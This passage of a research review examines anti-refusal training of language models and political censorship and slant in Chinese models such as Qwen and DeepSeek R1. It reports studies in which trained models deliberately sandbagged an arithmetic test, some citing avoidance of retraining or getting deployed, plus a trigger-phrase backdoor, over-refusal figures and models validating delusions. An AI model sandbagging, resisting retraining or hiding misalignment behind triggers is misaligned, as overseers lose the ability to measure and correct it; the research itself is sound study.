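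Khursheed and colleagues tried to remove the side effects while keeping the compliance. An example of harmful compliance doesn't show a model why the assistant complied. The assistant could be malicious, afraid to disagree, or a research tool doing its job. The researchers wrote what they call a constitution, a description of a helpful-only character and how it should behave, so that training would favour the research-tool explanation.

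They used the constitution in two versions of the training. In the first, they added questions about the character to both the supervised stage and reinforcement learning, where a grading model scored how well replies matched the constitution. The grader saw only the replies, not the reasoning before them. In the second, they also trained the models on synthetic documents (generated texts based on the constitution) before reinforcement learning.

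| Behaviour | After character training, compared with anti-refusal training alone |
|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Still high |
| Misaligned replies | Fewer |
| Regret after complying | Less |
| Refusal when the system prompt asks for it | More often |
| Agreement with delusions | Still common |
| Sandbagging | More, if training included the documents |

The models could have learned to hide their misalignment instead of losing it. Su and colleagues showed that this is possible in principle by training models on 500 examples of bad behaviour that followed a trigger phrase and 500 examples of good behaviour without it. The bad character then appeared almost only after the trigger. To check for this, Khursheed's team gave its models harmful requests and then asked them about power. Models trained on the documents became slightly more misaligned after the harmful requests, but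 much less so than other helpful-only models. The team also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked consistently.

The documents changed how Haiku reasoned. After training with only the added questions, it often cited its constitution and reasoned that it had no grounds to refuse. The version also trained on the documents almost never mentioned the constitution and usually just did the task. It also very rarely expressed regret. When asked about a harmful reply, it tended to say that it had no feelings or ethical doubts about the reply.

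The improvement partly reflects what the researchers chose to train. For example, they had to specify that the character obeys an instruction to refuse, because the models did not learn this from a general description of helpfulness. Problems that nobody thought to describe might therefore remain.

Research on ordinary assistants also suggests that good traits can spread from one kind of situation to another, much as bad ones do. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations improved OpenAI's models on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training didn't cover.

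### Agreement with delusions and deliberate underperformance

The researchers had included training against agreeing with delusions, but the models still often validated them. The two aims may be hard to combine, because a model has to learn to carry out harmful requests without objecting but to object when a user states something plainly false. The constitution includes this distinction, but nearly all the examples of compliance reward going along with the user.

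In the arithmetic test, the models trained on the documents sandbagged, or deliberately gave wrong answers, significantly more often than either ordinary models or the team's other helpful-only models. They reasoned explicitly that doing well would hinder their assigned goal. Some sandbagged even when they had been given no goal, and invented one, such as getting deployed or avoiding training that would remove an ability.

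This is a serious flaw in a model meant for capability tests. A company would have to choose between a version with more misaligned replies and one that might hide what it can do. But the test used an artificial threat of retraining, so sandbagging could be much rarer in ordinary capability tests. Anthropic's check of Opus 5 transcripts suggests that it can be, although Anthropic does not say whether it trained the helpful-only version of Opus 5 on similar documents.

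The models also responded less warmly to users. If someone mentioned a bereavement or a break-up and then asked about something else, an ordinary model almost always expressed sympathy before it answered. Many helpful-only models, including Haiku after the full character training, answered only the question. A system prompt that asked for compassion partly restored the sympathy. Its absence does little harm in a laboratory test but would be a flaw in a public chatbot.

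Even the best versions had not fully adopted the new character. When asked how it had been trained, Haiku often described itself as an ordinary harmless assistant. All the character-trained models were more misaligned when they answered without reasoning first.

### A shallow habit or a changed character

The experiments support two different accounts of what anti-refusal training does. One is that refusing is a shallow habit, and training removes it without changing the model's lasting values. The other is that a model that practises complying with harmful requests becomes a different kind of assistant.

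The most striking evidence that values can outlast this training is that Jinx, which answered nearly every harmful request, often disowned its answers afterwards. The reader who had experimented with tone took this as a sign that refusal is shallow and a sense of ethics lies deeper. One of the researchers put it slightly differently, saying that compliance was the shallow part because the models went back to their old values when pressed.

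Expressing regret is weak evidence that the models kept their old values, though. The training rewarded harmful answers to a first request and apparently did little to change how the models respond when asked about those answers later, so the regret could be another habit left over from the original safety training. If the old values still guided the models, an instruction to refuse harmful requests should have made those values easier to act on, but most of the existing models still complied with such requests.

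Experiments on base models give somewhat better support. Khursheed and colleagues trained several base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics examples. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests, although post-training had not taught them to. Recent pretraining text probably contains many chatbot conversations, so these models may learn the idea of a cautious assistant before post-training begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites other work in which models resisted later training and drifted back towards tendencies from pretraining.

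Existing safety training may also offer some protection. Anti-refusal training often misaligned base models more than it did models that had already learned to be harmless. In Wang's reinforcement learning experiments, rewarding bad advice misaligned a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini much more than the safety-trained version. But the protection is unreliable, since Wang's team found no meaningful difference between helpful-only and ordinary GPT-4o after training both on examples of bad advice.

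The argument that anti-refusal training changes a model's character rests on behaviour unrelated to refusing. After the training, GPT-4o recommended suicide to people who asked for ordinary help, and Haiku started to express a wish for greater capabilities. These side effects also depended on who wrote the compliant answers, and they shrank when the researchers described a better character. All of this is hard to explain if the training affects only refusals.

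Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 showed little of the misalignment that was obvious in Jinx, and even Jinx could disown its replies. Models seem to end up with a mixture of old and new behaviour, and different questions can bring out either. The overall evidence favours the view that the training changes a model's character rather than just removing a habit of refusing, but the change is uneven and leaves much of the original assistant in place.

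The researchers also looked inside their Qwen3-30B-A3B models for signs of conflict. They trained simple detectors for patterns of activity associated with emotions such as guilt, desperation and calm. They compared harmless questions with versions in which an added sentence revealed a harmful purpose. For example, they turned a question about which houseplants are poisonous into part of a plan to poison a roommate. When the models answered the harmful versions, the patterns for guilt and desperation were stronger, but the pattern for calm was generally stronger still.

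The models therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even though they answered both. The results give little support to the idea that the compliant answers hide a distressed, well-meaning assistant. But the detectors were trained on short stories that expressed each emotion, so they may have registered only that the subject was grim.

Researchers could test this more directly with OpenAI's persona features. They could train two copies of one model on the same harmful requests, one with neutral answers and the other with enthusiastic ones, and measure the toxic and assistant features before and after. If both copies stopped refusing but the features stayed the same, refusal would look like a habit separate from the model's character. If the assistant feature weakened in both copies, compliance itself would be changing the character. If it weakened only in the enthusiastic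 copy, the change would come from how the answers were written.

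## Political refusals in Chinese models and what remains when they are removed

Alibaba trains Qwen, its family of open models, not to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Khursheed and colleagues also tested a helpful-only version of Qwen, with its refusals removed, on such questions. It answered all of them, but nearly all of its answers took the Party's side.

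A model can restrict what users learn without refusing to answer. It can frame the subject as the Chinese Communist Party would, for example by playing down human rights concerns and leaving out critical views.

### Adding up refusals and slanted answers

The researchers used a measure that covers both. They counted a reply as censored if the model refused or if it answered in the Party's framing:

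censorship rate = (refusals + slanted answers) ÷ all replies

The table splits this rate into its parts, for models that reasoned before answering. The Claude models are the helpful-only versions.

| Model | Refusals | Slanted answers | Censorship rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.0% | 72.5% | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| The same model, refusals removed | 0% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
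| Jinx-32B | 5.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The researchers reported the censorship rate and the share of slanted answers, and the other columns are calculated from those two figures. For the ordinary Qwen3.5, subtracting the 72.5% of replies that were slanted from the 93.5% censorship rate leaves 21% refusals. The remaining 6.5% of replies were neither refusals nor slanted, although they may still have contained mistakes.

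In the altered version, refusals fell from 21% to zero, but slanted answers rose by 24 points and uncensored answers fell by 3 points. The combined rate of refusals and slanted answers therefore rose by 3 points, although counting only refusals could suggest that the censorship had gone.

Removing the refusals probably added little slant and mostly exposed how the model already answered these questions. The ordinary model answered 79% of the questions and slanted about 92% of those answers (72.5 ÷ 79). Had it answered the rest the same way, about 92% of all its replies would have been slanted, close to the altered model's 96.5%. The Qwen3.5 rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per model, so the rise from 93.5% to 96.5% may represent only six replies. When the models answered without reasoning first, the rate fell from 99.5% to 91.5%.

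Jinx's developers made it from Qwen3-32B, an older model, and there is no figure for that model before the change, so Jinx's lower rate does not show that they removed the slant more successfully. The Claude results have fairly large margins of error and are useful mainly as a check on the grading, because a grader that found the Party's framing everywhere would have flagged Claude's answers too.

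All these figures come from a reply one of the researchers posted in an online discussion of the study, so anyone who relies on them should check them against the full paper.

Companies now sell open models without the usual safeguards, according to Wright's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). A customer who buys such a version of a Chinese model could easily mistake its willingness to answer for a lack of censorship. Users who get a refusal at least know to look elsewhere, but they may not notice when a fluent answer is slanted.

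### Training in English, answers in Chinese

Khursheed's team got better results by training Qwen models on new examples meant to reduce refusals. The examples were all in English and none were aimed at political censorship, but the models refused fewer politically sensitive questions, even in Chinese. Some of the models also gave fewer slanted answers.

The team's written description of a helpful-only character included a principle against censorship. Training on it reduced censorship further but did not eliminate it.

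### Fewer refusals and more slant in newer Qwen models

A developer can also replace refusals with slanted answers in its own releases. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) asked several open models 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese, two on each of eight subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (pure Party talking points that deny established facts).

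| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Every model Frank tested scored about 1 on closely matched Western subjects, such as the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University. The slant is therefore specific to subjects that matter to the Party, not a general habit of defending governments.

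The trend in refusals is weaker than the table suggests. Refusals rose before they fell, and two of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were short stock replies that were close to refusals. The larger Qwen3.5 model that Khursheed's team tested still refused 21% of their questions. Frank also shows that small question sets can be unreliable. In a first screening with eight questions, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more than Western ones. With 32 questions, the gap shrank to 9 points.

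Another weakness of the slant scores is that AI judges tend to label replies as politically evasive when people do not. In another part of the study, Gemini labelled 43 of 96 replies as evasive in the Party's favour, and the human rater agreed on only 14 of the 43. No human has checked the perfect scores of 5. But human reviewers read Chinese-language replies from four models and classed 94% of those from Qwen2.5-7B as propaganda, so the slant in this family is not merely a grading error.

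The human reviews also show that refusal counts can be misleading. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused 12% of the questions, but the reviewers judged 88% of its replies accurate and none propaganda. Qwen2.5-7B refused none in that review, so it would look more open than GLM-4-9B if only refusals were counted.

### Deflection and omission

A model can also avoid a question without refusing it or giving a slanted answer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese avoided helping without an outright refusal, compared with 2% in English. Some of these answers sent the user to official channels, and others were too heavily hedged to be of much use.

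Omission is harder still to spot, because everything the reply does say may be accurate. With a reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1, researchers can compare the reasoning with the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for the 99 subjects with the most censored articles in a collection called the CDT dataset. For nearly all of them, R1's reasoning contained many more of the relevant keywords than its final answer did. R1 had evidently brought up the sensitive material in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer. Answers normally leave out some of the reasoning, so a comparison with harmless subjects would strengthen the evidence.

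Many tests cannot detect these differences. SpeechMap.ai, a project that tests what chatbots will discuss, put 50 questions about China to Chinese models in English, Chinese and Finnish. An AI model sorted the replies into complete, evasive and denied (China Media Project, 2025). A reply was complete if it contained enough information to answer the question. No category covered slant, so a detailed answer in the Party's framing could count as complete.

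### Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek R1

*R1dacted* (2025) reports that R1 censors political subjects even when people download it and run it themselves, so the cause is not just a filter on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek-V3, a general model that DeepSeek used in training R1, censored only 13.4% of 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. Selecting the prompts by R1's responses exaggerates the gap, but the result suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its later training. If so, another company could plausibly reverse it with further training.

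Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried this in early 2025. According to eWeek, it wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's "bias and censorship". Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the commercial example of a user asking how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the share price of Nvidia, the chip company. A model that avoids the subject of Taiwan is not much use to an investor with that question.

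Perplexity asked experts to identify about 300 subjects that China censors. It built a classifier to find questions about them in several languages, and collected 40,000 such prompts from users who had agreed to this use. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, it then trained R1 on pairs of questions and answers and called the result R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

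The replacement answers have the most influence on the model's slant, because the model learned from them what to say in place of the Party's line. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that Perplexity did not disclose where those answers came from.

Perplexity tested its model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges assessed how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer, which goes further than counting refusals. *R1 1776*, the model's download page, describes the answers as unbiased, accurate and factual, and says that reasoning ability stayed on a par with R1. The test described there does not directly measure whether the answers were true or had acquired a different slant.

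### What outsiders found in R1 1776

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 for subjects it would not discuss, without relying on a fixed list of questions. At full precision, the model refused none of the politically sensitive subjects they examined. A compressed copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, refused ten groups of these subjects.

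Perplexity's customers were getting the refusals too. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the paid service ran the compressed version. The company had evaluated the uncompressed version during development, so its results did not reflect the model customers were using. One plausible explanation for the refusals is that retraining changed many parameters only slightly, and rounding them during compression cancelled some of those changes. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

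R1 1776 also refused many requests in Chinese in a test by a developer known as xlr8harder, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. He gave several models 50 requests in different languages, including one for an essay on China's internet censorship. He ran the test within weeks of R1 1776's release, probably before Perplexity's fix, so compression may account for some of the refusals.

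Incomplete training may explain other refusals. In the same test, an ordinary Qwen model answered most sensitive requests in English but only about half in Chinese. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less willing in Chinese, though Anthropic had no apparent reason to train it to follow the Party's rules. The developer suspected that the models had failed to generalise from one language to another. In Khursheed's results, English examples reduced refusals in Chinese, so such generalisation is possible but evidently not guaranteed.

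Microsoft compared R1 1776 with its own retrained version of R1, so it is both an outside tester and a competitor. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes training on about 350,000 examples in several languages, on subjects "with reported biases", and on 110,000 examples about safety and declining requests. Microsoft was therefore trying to remove one kind of refusal while strengthening another. It reports that its model did better than both R1 and R1 1776 in nearly all categories of HarmBench, the set of plainly worded harmful requests. That result is little evidence of how the models answer political questions.

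None of these three outside tests measured whether R1 1776's political answers were accurate or slanted. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on refusals and left hidden biases for later work. Perplexity claims that the model is unbiased and no longer refuses, but only the second claim has independent support, and that support is partial.

### Who decides what counts as neutral

Chatbot services in China must comply with strict censorship standards set by law, as Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, so the state has a large say in which answers are acceptable. When Perplexity retrained R1, it took over that role for its own version. Its experts chose subjects because China censors them, and undisclosed sources supplied the answers. The training was therefore not designed to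 correct a slant on matters that are sensitive in the United States or elsewhere.

Some disputes over neutrality have a factual answer. A reply that denies that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 is wrong from any political standpoint, and a grader can check it against the historical record. Whether Taiwan ought to be part of China is a question of values. A grader can check whether a reply describes the main positions correctly, but has to judge how much space each deserves. Reporting false statements separately from one-sided framing would be more informative than a single score for slant that combines them.

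Frank's matched questions can reveal inconsistent treatment without anyone first having to write a perfectly neutral answer. For example, a model might defend the government when asked about Tiananmen Square but give a balanced history when asked about Kent State. The method still depends on fair pairs. Frank matches Xinjiang with the American internment of Japanese people during the Second World War, and a critic could object that the first is recent and the second long past.

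Western chatbots are not a neutral standard either. In tests reported by Fortune (2026), researchers gave ten commercial models, most of them American, identical requests for political criticism. The models refused 34% of the requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of those about five freer countries. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so the pattern is avoidable. A developer that used one of the more cautious models to write replacement answers could pass on its reluctance to criticise those governments.

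The choice of grader raises the same difficulty. Frank found that some leading models refuse even to classify answers about subjects the Party considers sensitive. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* asked four Chinese models to label requests by how likely they were to lead to collective action. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, refused to label 84.7% of requests that were political, concerned China and had high potential for such action. It labelled all the matched requests that were not political. If a model like this graded a censorship test, many of the most sensitive replies would go unscored.
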